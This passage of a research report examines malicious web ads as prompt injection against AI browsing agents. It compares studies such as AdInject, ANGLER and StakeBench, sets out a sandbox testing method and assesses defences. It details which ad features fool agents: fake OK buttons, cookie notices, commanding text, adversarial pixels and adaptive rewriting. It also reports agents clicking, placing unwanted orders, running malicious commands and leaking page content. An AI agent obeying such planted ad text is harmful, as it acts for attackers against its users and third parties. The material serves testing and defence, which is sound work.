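
But these figures partly reflect a reasonable habit of closing pop-ups. In its default form, the ad was a pop-up over the page, and clicking its button closed it, as labeled, without opening another page. An agent that closes a pop-up to see the page behind it is behaving much as a person would. The mistake is trusting a label written by the advertiser, which would be false in a real attack.

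The habit doesn't explain all the clicks, because GPT-4o also clicked banner and sidebar ads, where a claim to be blocking the page is much less plausible (results below).

Zhang and colleagues read 50 notes written before clicking by each of two kinds of agent on OSWorld. Agents that saw only a screenshot mentioned the pop-up's fake "OK" button in 52% of the notes and its summary of the user's request in 2%. Agents that also had the accessibility tree mentioned the button in 6% and the summary in 62%. This suggests that agents working from pictures are influenced most by a false button, while those that read text are influenced most by a plausible explanation.

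A person who read only the agent's reasoning would have missed some of the attacks. In one example, the agent wrote that it would click the departure field on an airline's website, but it then followed the pop-up's instruction.

The attack tended to fail when the page already contained the answer to the user's question, when the user had named a familiar tool such as a terminal, or when the agent decided that the task was finished or impossible. An agent looking up one fact may therefore be harder to attack than one working through a long series of forms.

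### The pop-up study with a weaker attacker

The 86% average is for an attacker who knows the user's request and the pop-up's exact position, which an ad buyer normally doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also changed the pop-up one feature at a time, using GPT-4-Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table gives the share of steps on which the agent clicked the pop-up.

| Change to the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, tree and numbered screenshot | VisualWebArena, tree and numbered screenshot |
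|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus alert instead of the user's request | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the user's request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| "Click here" instead of an exact position | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| "ADVERTISEMENT" instead of "OK" | 66.5% | 77.9% | 56–57% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| No text | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

On VisualWebArena, which is closer than OSWorld to the work of a web agent, a wrong or vague guess cut the attacker's success rate from 62.1% to 8.0%. In AdInject's comparison, too, a guess on its own rarely worked on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues made their guesses with a single prompt, based on what was on the screen, and think an attacker with the user's browsing history might do better.

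The virus alert affected some agents much more than others. It worked almost as well as the user's own request on the agent that saw only screenshots, which tended to deal with the supposed virus before returning to its task. The other agents also received the alert as text in their accessibility trees, and the researchers suspect that safety training on text protected them.

Knowing the pop-up's position mattered most to the screenshot-only agent. When the pop-up read "click here" instead of giving its coordinates, this agent clicked it on 11.3% of steps, about as often as when the pop-up gave random coordinates (11.8%). Agents with numbered elements didn't need the coordinates because the software had already numbered the pop-up.

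A display advertiser usually doesn't know the user's request or the ad's position, but each test removed only one of these advantages. Removing both could have a much larger effect than removing either alone. Malicious ads can still work without this information, though. AdInject's ad uses neither the request nor the coordinates, and GPT-4o clicked it in 93.5% of trials. Its wording suits almost any task, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user asked for.

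The "ADVERTISEMENT" label did not reliably protect agents, which still clicked the ad on more than half of the steps in all three set-ups. The label's effect may be even smaller than it appears in the table, because the label replaced the "OK" and so also removed the fake button. Screenshot-only agents often mentioned that button, and their click rate fell the most.

The researchers also tried putting an advertisement notice before the malicious text in the pop-up's accessibility label. This lowered the rate from 91.8% to 77.1% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 56.9% on VisualWebArena. Removing the malicious text from the label lowered it further on both benchmarks. Real ad notices are usually in small print, so an agent that reads screenshots may overlook them. But these tests used models from 2024, and newer models may give ad notices more weight.

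### Size, placement and wording fitted to the site

Wang and colleagues varied the size and style of their ad on VisualWebArena. In these tests, GPT-4o saw a screenshot with numbered elements.

| Version of the ad | Tasks in which GPT-4o clicked | Average steps before the click |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up, 4% of the screen | 38.0% | 8.5 |
| Pop-up, 8% of the screen | 94.0% | 1.8 |
| Pop-up, 12% of the screen | 94.4% | 1.2 |
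| Banner, default size | 77.3% | 2.7 |
| Sidebar, default size | 81.0% | 3.8 |

The size result seems to conflict with the pop-up study, where halving the size made little difference. Legibility probably explains the difference. AdInject's text shrank with the ad, while the other study's pop-ups could be so large that even at half size they were bigger than a standard 300 × 250 ad. If legibility is the reason, a small ad protects only agents that rely on the picture, because an agent can read the same words in the accessibility tree whatever the ad's size. Neither study tested size on an agent that had only the tree.

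The banner result is more relevant to display ads than the 94% result for pop-ups, because banners are what most advertisers can buy. The sidebar figure is less certain because the researchers used a pop-up on sites without a sidebar.

The optimised version of AdInject, which works guesses about likely tasks into the ad's text, raised click rates most where the basic ad got the fewest clicks. With only the accessibility tree, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked the basic ad in 37.9% of trials and the optimised one in 63.9%. With a screenshot as well, the rate rose from 66.7% to 77.3%. GPT-4o's rate was already higher and had less room to rise, going from 73.2% to 79.2% with the tree alone and from 93.5% to 94.9% with both.

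It isn't clear that the guesses caused the improvement. The published example of a fitted ad is more than three times as long as the basic one and repeats the request to click. The model that wrote the new text also had instructions to use a strongly commanding tone. Separating these effects would have required an equally long and forceful ad about tasks that don't suit the site.

How an agent reads the page can matter as much as which model it uses. Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 31.5% to 67.1%, close to the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A claim that something is blocking the page may be more convincing when the model can see a box over the page.

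On OSWorld, Wang and colleagues used 17 tasks about the browser itself, such as clearing its history, and 26 tasks on websites. GPT-4o clicked the ads in 78% to 96% of trials, depending on the tasks and on how it saw the screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked in 36% to 67% of trials, and less often on the website tasks. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate computer interfaces, had the lowest rates, at 22% and 24%. The researchers suggest that UI-TARS focuses better on its task. Another possibility is that a specialised model responds less to any written argument, whether good or bad.

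### Ads that deceive through their picture

AdInject's attack depends on text. Navot's *Magnetic Ads* instead tests whether a picture can make a model misidentify where a button is. It is a student project for a deep learning course, and its tests are small.

Navot tested the visible version on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, an open model from the research institute Ai2. He showed each model screenshots that included an ad with fake page elements and asked where to click to get a deal. Each model chose a point inside the ad three times out of three. A model that chose such an ad only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of that result. The question also favours the attack, because an honest ad offering a deal could be a correct answer. No agent actually clicked anything.

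The invisible version is less relevant to current agents. Navot lacked the computing power to attack a large model and instead used a version of YOLO, a small program that draws boxes around objects in pictures. Navot trained it on about 60 screenshots to find search bars and shopping buttons on three websites. The program can't read a user's request or follow an instruction.

The attack worked on this detector, and Navot balanced strength and concealment well by letting each colour value in the ad change by up to 5% of its range. On a textured picture, people had to zoom in a long way to notice the changes. One altered ad could imitate several page elements at once, and it still worked on other pages and in other positions. A change in screen resolution breaks the attack, and even small changes in how the model prepares its images would too.

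Peer-reviewed research also covers altered images, but it doesn't quite fit display ads. According to Navot, an attack that Chen Henry Wu and colleagues published at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations mainly concerns malicious product photos in online marketplaces. A seller who pays for a sponsored listing normally supplies the photo, so the attack seems better suited to shopping results than to banners. WebInject, which appeared at another 2025 conference, alters the pixels of a whole web page, which an advertiser can't do.

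Later work addresses some of the weaknesses of *Magnetic Ads*. *MIP against Agent* (2025) confines the altered pixels to a patch of the screen, which is designed to work with unfamiliar requests and screen layouts. It also accounts for the resizing that an agent's software usually applies to a screenshot before passing it to the model. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence from screenshot to action on five openly available models, using patches on web pages that the researchers controlled. In some successful attacks, the agent ran a malicious terminal command and then returned to the user's task, so the user could have received a normal-looking result.

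Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, designed two attacks specifically for ad banners. One alters the banner's pixels so that the model, when asked to find an element, returns a location that seems to fit that element rather than the banner's own location, which a checking program would flag. The other puts a fake cookie notice in the banner. The fake notice seems more practical because it needs no hidden pixel changes. Like AdInject's ad, it presents the attacker's link as a step agents expect to complete before they can use a page.

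None of this work sent an altered image through an ad network. For now, ads with visible fakes are the more credible threat to agents that read screenshots.

### Newer models

*ANGLER* provides the most recent evidence on ads. It runs its attacks on REEF, a set of nine working copies of websites, such as Walmart, GitHub and YouTube, with invented users. Each trial combines an ordinary task with one of 326 malicious goals, such as sending a message, changing an account setting or placing an order. A program then checks the state of the website, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

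The malicious ads are promoted cards or corner ads that offer the agent a shortcut or an assistant. If the agent clicks, a second message on the next page is meant to get the agent to complete the malicious goal. The table shows the results for ads and how often agents engaged with pop-ups.

| Model | Ads: goal met | Ads: engagement rate | Pop-ups: engagement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 56.3% | 83.3% |
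| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.3% | 58.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.7% | 15.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 14.1% | 34.8% | 69.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.6% | 54.3% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.1% | 55.9% | 63.1% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models engaged with ads far less than their older ones. The 2024 results for GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how an agent that uses GPT-6.1 Sol would behave. But newer models aren't always safer. The attacker succeeded more often with Qwen3.7-Flash than with Qwen3-VL, and much more often with GLM-5V-Turbo than with GLM-4.6V-Flash, though the models in each pair may also differ in size and purpose.

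The table also shows that counting only clicks would miss differences in how often attacks succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5V-Turbo engaged with ads about equally often, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 met the attacker's goal about once for every seven ads it engaged with, and GLM-5V-Turbo about twice for every three. GLM-5V-Turbo may be less cautious after the click, or better at finishing tasks, including the attacker's. These ratios are approximate because an agent can meet the goal without a recorded click. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the goal in 2.2% of trials with instructions hidden in ordinary page content, but never clicked the link or button the researchers tracked.

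Ads may sometimes work on the two most resistant models, even though both had success rates of zero. *ANGLER* doesn't give the number of ad trials per model, but a rate of 1.8% would fit one click in about 55 trials or two in about 110. If ads had a true success rate of 2% against a model, none would succeed in 55 trials about a third of the time, and none in 110 trials about a tenth of the time. Repeating the full evaluation on Qwen3-VL gave overall success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. The rates for a single type of attack are based on fewer trials and could vary more.

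The attacker was also fairly limited. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrote the attacks, but it had to keep prescribed text and could change only some colours and fonts. In tests on Qwen3-VL, the adaptive methods helped the attacker complete attacks but hardly changed how often the agent engaged with them, so they would be of little use against an agent that doesn't click. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) reports far higher success rates with an attacker that knew the user's task and rewrote innocent-looking pop-ups to defeat each defence.

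The two models are not resistant to every kind of injection. When the attacker's text was added to the user's message, it succeeded in 32.5% of trials with GPT-6.1 Sol. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, *ANGLER* gives 39.8% in its table and 32.9% in its text. This suggests that the models' resistance depends partly on whether they can distinguish the web page's text from the user's. If an agent's software pasted a page's contents into the user's message, an ad on that page might be more dangerous than these results imply.

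Because the agents couldn't leave the website, the study's success rate could overestimate or underestimate that of real ads. The attacker in the study could put its second message on the trusted site, where the agent was already able to place orders or change settings. A real advertiser would have to persuade the agent to return to that site and do those things, or to hand over something valuable on the landing page. But a real advertiser also controls the whole landing page and isn't limited to a short message. The engagement rate depends less on what happens after the click, so it is easier to apply to real ads.

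### Why AdInject and ANGLER can't be compared directly

AdInject reported an attack success rate of 93.5% for GPT-4o, while *ANGLER* reported 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different models, wording and definitions of success, so the gap between these results doesn't show that the problem has almost disappeared.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which clicked AdInject's ad in 93.5% of trials and engaged with *ANGLER*'s ads in 56.3%. Much of that gap must come from something other than the choice of model, although the two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

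The ads' wording is a likely cause of the difference between the AdInject and *ANGLER* results. AdInject's ad says the agent can't continue without a click, while *ANGLER*'s ads offer help that the agent can decline. *ANGLER*'s pop-ups are more like AdInject's ad because they cover the page and usually present the click as a required check. GPT-4o engaged with these pop-ups in 83.3% of trials.

The definitions of success differ even more. AdInject counts a click on the ad as success, while *ANGLER* requires a lasting change to the website. AdInject's test ended at the click, so its success rate would be zero for every model under *ANGLER*'s definition. Under AdInject's definition, *ANGLER*'s success rate for ads on GPT-4o would be 56.3% instead of 29.3%.

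None of the four studies tested GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AdInject's ad. The two models engaged with only 5.4% and 2.3% of *ANGLER*'s pop-ups, respectively, so they would probably ignore AdInject's ad most of the time too. GLM-5V-Turbo engaged with 63.1% of the pop-ups, so its result doesn't support the same prediction.

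## Test an agent against malicious ads

Operators can't predict from published results how their own agent will behave, because the outcome depends on the combination of model and surrounding software. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, through text planted mostly in product reviews. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attacks' success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. Operators therefore need to test the agent they run, with its usual model, instructions, browser settings and step limit, and test it again when any of these changes.

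Such a test is affordable. Model fees for the StakeBench benchmark came to about $850, which covered 3,168 attacked runs, the control runs and automated grading.

### Build a closed sandbox

The tester hosts a copy of a website, a small ad server, a landing page and the logs, and uses no live ad network or real users. A malicious ad on a real network could reach strangers, and an agent that clicked honest ads would cost their advertisers money. Pouryousef and colleagues had a similar concern when they surveyed ads in agent tools, so they called only tools that wouldn't trigger billable ad events. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used local mock sites, invented login details and harmless download files for AdaptiveVPI, a 2026 benchmark of defences.

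The website, the ad and the landing page each need their own domain, or the frame won't separate the ad from the page. The sandbox should block all outgoing traffic except the agent's calls to its model.

Before each trial, the tester restores the website to its starting state. *ANGLER* clears the browser's stored data, reloads the site, and checks that the attacker's goal isn't already met. Without that check, an order left over from one trial could count as a successful attack in the next.

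### Choose tasks on pages that carry ads

The best tasks come from the agent's real workload on sites that sell ad space, such as news sites, shops, classifieds sites and search engines. WebArena, a public set of websites that researchers can host themselves, is a reasonable substitute. It includes the shop that StakeBench uses.

The wording of a user's request affects how often an attack succeeds. In one StakeBench experiment, the attack succeeded in 78% of runs when the request described an urgent situation and allowed the agent to buy with the account's saved details. Removing the permission lowered this to 66%, and removing the urgency lowered it to 61%. Test requests should therefore give the agent as much freedom as real users give it.

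Tests should also vary how closely the attacker's goal resembles the user's task. When the planted review recommended another product of the kind the user wanted, the two agents bought it in 71% and 79% of runs. When it recommended a product from a different category, the rates were 31% and 28%. Testing only with ads unrelated to the task could make an agent look much safer than it is.

### Reproduce what an advertiser can buy

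A realistic test lets the attacker control one ad slot and nothing else on the page. *Prismata* (2026), a study of how to confine injections, similarly places its attacks only where an outside party could realistically change the page. *MIRAGE* (2026), which attacks agents through altered images, limits the attacker to a bounded third-party region.

For display ads, the tester needs the following:

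- **Size:** standard slots, such as 300 × 250 and 728 × 90 pixels, in a browser window as large as the one the agent normally uses.
- **Frame:** a cross-origin frame around the ad. If the agent's software skips frames, that is a genuine result, but a second run without the frame shows what a software update might expose.
- **Timing:** the delays and lazy loading of the real page.
- **Label:** the publisher's usual "Ad" or "Sponsored" notice, which the attacker can't remove and which can affect what agents choose.
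- **Text:** Google's 30- and 90-character fields for ads that Google lays out, and whatever is legible for an uploaded image.

The tester should give sponsored results the same text limits and put them in their usual place on the results page. If the agent receives ads through tools, the tester should include both ads in separate data fields and ads marked only in running text. Among the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues collected, those in separate fields disclosed an average of 3.0 of the five items the researchers looked for, compared with 1.2 for those marked in the text.

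Someone who hasn't seen the agent's tasks should write the ads. For a banner, the writer can study the site's homepage, as a real ad buyer could. For a search ad, the writer can also know the keyword.

Varying the ad's wording and its destination separately helps isolate the effect of each. AdaptiveVPI combines six pop-up texts with three kinds of harm on ten websites, which gives 180 cases for each type of agent. If an agent resists a download but enters a password after reading the same text, the difference comes from what happens after the click.

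### Run each task three ways

Each task needs one run with a malicious ad and two control runs, one with an empty ad slot and one with an ordinary ad. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks with an empty slot, 57% with an ordinary ad and 45% with a malicious one. Ads in general then account for about 3 percentage points of the loss, and the malicious content for about 12.

The empty-slot control matters because agents often fail even when no one attacks them. The agents in *ANGLER* completed 61.9% of their tasks on clean pages and 44.4% under attack. Most of the failures under attack would probably have happened anyway, but without the clean-page figure, the attacks would seem to have caused all of them.

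Some of the ordinary ads should be relevant to the task. An agent shopping for boots may sensibly click an ordinary ad for boots, so its click rate on such ads is the fair baseline for its click rate on malicious ads that make similar offers.

The tester should mix the three versions in random order over the same days. Otherwise an update to the model could look like an effect of the ads.

### Record five outcomes separately

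| Outcome | What counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The ad is in the model's input | Saved page text, accessibility trees and screenshots |
| Engagement | The agent clicks or otherwise activates the ad | The ad server's click log |
| Harmful outcome | The agent does what the attacker wanted | The landing page's log, the website's state or the agent's answer |
| Recovery | The agent undoes the harm before it stops | The website's state during the run and at the end |
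| Task success | The agent does what the user asked | The website's final state or the agent's answer |

If each ad contains an invented brand name, the tester can search the saved page text for that name to check whether the agent was exposed to the ad. For an image ad, the tester has to check that the ad is visible and legible in a saved screenshot.

Unless a test records whether the agent reached the planted text, an agent that fails before getting there can look safe. StakeBench tested this by starting BrowserUse at different points in the same shopping task. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began on the shop's homepage and 97.2% of those that began at the planted text. The recorded runs suggested that the agent often failed before it reached the text, so a more capable agent could be attacked more often even if it were no more likely to obey the text once it saw it.

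A test for harm after a click should use a landing page that gives the agent something specific to do. AdaptiveVPI counts harm when the agent requests the malicious file, types any text into the fake login page, or clicks to grant the attacker permission. Counting typed text is sensible because a real page could capture the text before the agent submitted it. AdaptiveVPI calls arrival at the attacker's page "diversion" and uses "engagement" for what the agent does there, so its engagement figures aren't comparable with *ANGLER*'s.

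An ad can also do harm without a click, for example by changing which hotel the agent recommends. To detect this, the tester runs the same task once with the malicious ad and once with an ordinary ad, then compares the agent's answers.

If an attack's effect has disappeared by the time the agent stops, *ANGLER* records a near miss instead of a success. This works when the agent adds an item to the basket and later removes it, but not when it gives away a password, because the attacker keeps the password even if the agent leaves the page and finishes its task. The tester should decide in advance which harms are irreversible and count each one as a successful attack as soon as it happens.

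Programs that check logs and website states judge whether an attack succeeded more reliably than a model that reads the transcript. StakeBench's judge, GPT-5, agreed with human reviewers on 90.7% of the attack-success labels. That agreement is good enough for comparing attacks that succeed about half the time. But if the true success rate were 1%, a judge that wrongly reported success in 2% of runs would report more false successes than real ones.

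### Decide whose harm to count

A malicious ad can harm people other than the agent's user. StakeBench groups its 12 attack objectives by whether they harm users, sellers or the shopping platform. Users may end up with unwanted purchases or have their address disclosed, sellers may get false reviews or cancelled orders, and the platform may have agents stuck in endless loops.

StakeBench labels each run for attack success, disruption of the user's task, and irregular behaviour such as looping. Attacks on users succeeded in about 50% of runs but disrupted the task in only about 19%, so an operator who checked only whether the agent finished its task would have missed many successful attacks. Attacks on sellers succeeded somewhat more often and disrupted the task in 35% to 39% of runs.

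This approach suits a test of ads, but the existing cases don't cover them. StakeBench's attacker writes reviews, ratings and product details, and can't add new elements such as pop-ups to the page. A tester would have to add an ad slot and two more parties, the honest advertiser and the publisher. The ordinary-ad control already gives one measure of harm to advertisers, since every pointless click would cost one of them money. To measure harm to the publisher, the tester could count unwanted posts, orders or account changes on its site.

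StakeBench's platform figures are a less useful example to follow. The researchers decided in advance which attacks on users and sellers also harm the platform, and they counted every attack on users or sellers through the website as harming the platform in at least one way. For three of the four kinds of platform harm, the rates are therefore only a regrouping of the other results.

### Calculate the chance of harm per visit

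The sandbox results can be combined with an estimate of how often malicious ads appear. The formula for the five conditions given earlier becomes:

P(harm per visit) = P(ad served) × P(ad in the observation | served) × P(agent engages | in the observation) × P(harm | engages)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor covers everything up to the ad's arrival on the page, including the purchase and the review. A sandbox can't measure it, so the tester has to assume a value. The example below uses two hypothetical delivery rates and *ANGLER*'s results for GPT-4o.

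| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious ad served | 1 in 10,000 visits | Hypothetical |
| Ad in the observation | 60% | Hypothetical |
| Agent engages | 56.3% | *ANGLER* |
| Harm follows | 52% | *ANGLER*'s 29.3% success rate ÷ 56.3% |

The product is about 0.0000176, or about 18 harmful visits per million. The same million visits would produce about 34 clicks on the ad. If the ad appeared on only one visit in a million, there would be about 18 harmful visits in 100 million. How often the ad appears is the factor with the least evidence, and it can change the answer a hundredfold, so a report should give the measured rate per exposure separately from any estimate per visit.

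The 52% is approximate because it assumes that every successful attack began with a click, yet 2.2% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded with no clicks recorded. If 2.2 percentage points of GPT-4o's 29.3% attack success rate also came without a recorded click, the chance of harm after a click would be 27.1 ÷ 56.3, or 48%.

The final estimate doesn't depend on this split, because multiplying 56.3% by 52% gives back the 29.3% success rate, which includes harm with or without a click. The split is useful for deciding whether to work on preventing clicks or on limiting what happens after them.

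The example may also slightly underestimate harm because *ANGLER* divides by all trials, and in some of them the agent may have finished before the ad appeared. The 56.3% may therefore already include some missed exposures, and applying the 60% would count them twice. A tester who records exposure can avoid this by dividing by exposed trials only.

In the opposite direction, *ANGLER* selects attacks that it expects to succeed, so an average malicious ad would probably do worse.

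### What zero successes mean

Suppose an agent sees malicious ads in 100 trials and none of them causes harm. If the true chance of harm per exposure is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A true success rate above 3% would have produced at least one success in 100 trials more than 95% of the time. Lower rates remain plausible, and a rate just under 3% would still mean almost 30,000 harmful outcomes in a million exposures. For other numbers of trials without a success, the 95% upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

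| Independent trials, no successes | 95% upper bound | Harmful outcomes per million exposures at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

At the delivery rates in the example, the ad would reach the model 60 times in a million visits, so a 3% bound on harm per exposure would allow about two harmful outcomes in those visits.

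Very low bounds take a long time to establish because they require many trials. GPT-4o needed an average of 94 seconds per trial in *ANGLER*. At that speed, running 100 trials in a single browser takes less than three hours, and running 30,000 takes about 33 days.

Repeating the same few tasks doesn't solve this problem. If a tester runs ten tasks ten times each, and repeats of a task tend to end the same way, the 100 trials may provide little more information than ten trials, for which the upper bound is 26%.

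The formula also doesn't apply when the attacker adapts. *ANGLER* uses earlier outcomes to rewrite its attacks and to select the version most likely to succeed, so its trials aren't independent. The chance of success changes during the test, and ads that descend from the same text tend to succeed or fail together. With 50 trials per website and model, *ANGLER* found 713 successful attacks, compared with 545 with random selection.

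*ANGLER* reports 0.0% success rates for ads against GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even if each model had seen exactly 100 ads, these results therefore wouldn't establish a 3% upper bound on the true success rate.

Adaptive attacks are still worth using because they find weaknesses that a fixed ad would miss. The tester can separate the search from the measurement by letting an attacker improve its ads on one set of tasks, then running the best ads, unchanged, on new tasks. The bound then applies to those ads and that kind of task. The search could use a cheaper agent, since AdaptiveVPI found that pages refined against one agent also worked on others.

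### Common errors

Most of these errors exaggerate the risk. Testing only one wording of an injection more often understates it, because a filter that recognises that wording can score perfectly and still miss a reworded version. The best check for most of these errors is to change one feature of the test and see whether the result changes.

| Error | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A pop-up that no network would sell | The ad covers the article, and clicks fall when the same ad moves into a standard slot | Use slot sizes and positions that publishers sell |
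| An ad outside a frame | The ad's text is in the publisher's own document, and exposure falls when the tester adds a frame | Serve the ad from another domain in a frame |
| Knowledge of the user's request | The ad repeats words from the task, and clicks fall when the tester swaps ads between tasks | Have someone who hasn't seen the tasks write the ads |
| Clicks reported as harm | The success rate equals the click rate, and there is no landing-page log | Add a landing page and count what the agent does there |
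| One fixed wording | Every trial uses the same text, and a small rewrite changes the result | Use several wordings, including some from an adaptive search |

AdInject's default test had several of these errors. For example, the researchers closed the ad after each click without opening a landing page, because they had found that an agent would keep clicking if nothing on the page changed. Opening a test landing page also prevents the repeated clicks, and it lets the tester see what the agent does next.

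## Choose protections and know their limits

Each protection against malicious ads targets one of the five conditions for harm. It makes the ad harder to buy or get approved, keeps it away from the model, makes the model less likely to act on it, or limits what the action can do. Researchers have measured few of these effects. Most published numbers are for warnings in the prompt, which are one of the weaker protections.

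### Checks and limits at the ad network

Checking each ad against a list of known injection phrases costs little, but it mostly catches blunt commands, which AdInject's agents ignored anyway.

A rule against imitation would do more. A network could reject any creative that contains a fake close button, cookie notice or system message. Reviewers could then reject AdInject's ad without deciding whether the advertiser meant to fool a person or a machine. For ads with real page text, the network could also look for words that appear in the accessibility tree but not on the screen. This check would also flag honest image descriptions, so someone would have to judge whether the words describe the picture.

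The network could also show new ads to a few agents in a sandbox and watch how the agents behave. This requires several model runs per ad, so a network with billions of ads would probably reserve it for new accounts and text-heavy formats.

Limits on what an ad can contain work earlier, because an attacker can't buy an ad format that the network doesn't offer. Google, for example, makes advertisers choose button labels from a fixed menu. A stricter limit would freeze an ad's content at approval, so it could no longer load from a feed or another company's server. Advertisers would lose live prices and their choice of ad server, so networks are unlikely to go that far to protect agents. A decoy search ad still passes all of these checks.

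### What the publisher controls

Category blocks remove whole groups of ads before they run, which costs some revenue. They help against scams that stay in one category, but an attacker who wants to reach agents can pose as a seller of anything. Blocking a specific advertiser works only after someone has noticed the problem.

Publishers can also sandbox the frame around an ad, which tells the browser to block certain actions, such as redirecting the whole tab. They usually have to let links open, because an ad without a working link is worth little. They have even less control over the frame's contents. A website can send the browser a content security policy, a list of what its pages may load and run. But *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026), a paper on ad targeting inside the browser, explains that a framed page from an ad company's own server follows the ad company's policy.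 The publisher can limit which sites may appear in frames, but publishers routinely leave that setting open for ads.

Even the strictest sandbox lets an ad display text, which can carry an injection. A frame helps against injection mainly by marking where the publisher's page ends, so that the agent's software can remove or label the content inside the frame. A publisher that copies ads into its own HTML removes that boundary.

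### Ad filters in the agent's browser

The agent's developer can install an ad blocker. One of the two kinds of rules in its filter lists stops the browser from requesting addresses that serve ads. Ads that match these rules never reach the agent, whether it reads text or screenshots.

Other rules hide named parts of a page after the browser loads them, so they may not protect every agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers and browser assistants in January and February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome could both read elements that the page had hidden, so they might also read an ad that a blocker had only hidden.

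Blocking ads reduces loading time and token use, but some sites turn away visitors who use ad blockers, and the agent's task then fails. Neither AdInject nor the pop-up study tested a blocker, and their ads would have been a poor test of one because they didn't come from an ad network's address.

Native ads are harder to filter when the publisher serves them from its own address in the same HTML as its articles. A filter list can then match only a label or the name of a page element, and the publisher can change both. Filter lists made for web pages also work poorly in agent tools, where EasyList recognised very few of the paid links.

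Sponsored listings pose a different problem because the user may want them. If someone asks for the cheapest waterproof boots, an agent serves them badly by skipping the cheapest pair because the seller paid for its position. The developer could keep the listing and pass the agent only fields with a fixed meaning, such as price and size. Even then, the seller writes the product's name, which could contain an injection.

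### The publishers' objection

Publishers can fairly object to ad blocking, since ads pay for the pages agents read. A newspaper pays to serve a page to an agent with an ad blocker but earns nothing from the visit. If enough readers send such agents, publishers will produce less worth reading.

One reply is that advertisers don't want to pay for these visits. The industry's definitions already count most automated traffic as invalid, so in principle the publisher shouldn't earn anything from it. This reply is weaker when an agent shops for a real customer, because an advertiser might want to pay to reach that customer.

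The software could also load the ad for the person at the screen and leave it out of the model's input. The publisher would keep its income, but the advertiser would pay for the ad even if nobody was watching the screen.

Publishers can't currently assure AI companies that the ads are safe, and nobody at the newspaper has read the ad text. Their objection is a better reason to find another way to pay for the page, such as charging AI companies for access, than to give that text to the model.

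### Withholding unrelated frames

Google's published design for Chrome goes furthest here. As Parker describes it, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. A gating function that never sees untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant, and the model doesn't receive frames from any others. Parker gives the example of a page whose banner ads are visible to the user but not to the agent. If this works as described, it prevents most ads sold through exchanges from reaching the model.

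But Parker also says that Google's first version was simpler and tracked only the set of origins where the agent may act. He gives no success rates. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeated that Chrome confines the agent to origins relevant to its task, but it did not mention frames or ads. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* calls the agent feature experimental and urges users to be careful with it.

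Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test gives an outside view of what several products did in early 2026.

| Product | Read frames from another site? | Typed into a page when the user asked? | Typed when the page gave the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in auto browse | No |
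| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The three products in the last row kept out every frame, including frames from the same site, but they couldn't do anything on a page. The last column also needs careful interpretation because the researchers had asked the assistants to do what the page instructed, so Atlas was partly obeying its user.

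The researchers also showed that a frame embedded in a page, as a malicious ad would be, could get Atlas to steal content from the surrounding page. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a complete injection attack.

The result for Chrome doesn't prove that Google's design fails. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked about whole pages, so a gating function might reasonably have let the frames through, and auto browse had just come out. They also note that Google doesn't explain how it judges relevance or how well that judgment withstands malicious input. Still, anyone who relied on the published design in early 2026 could have been wrong about what the model received.

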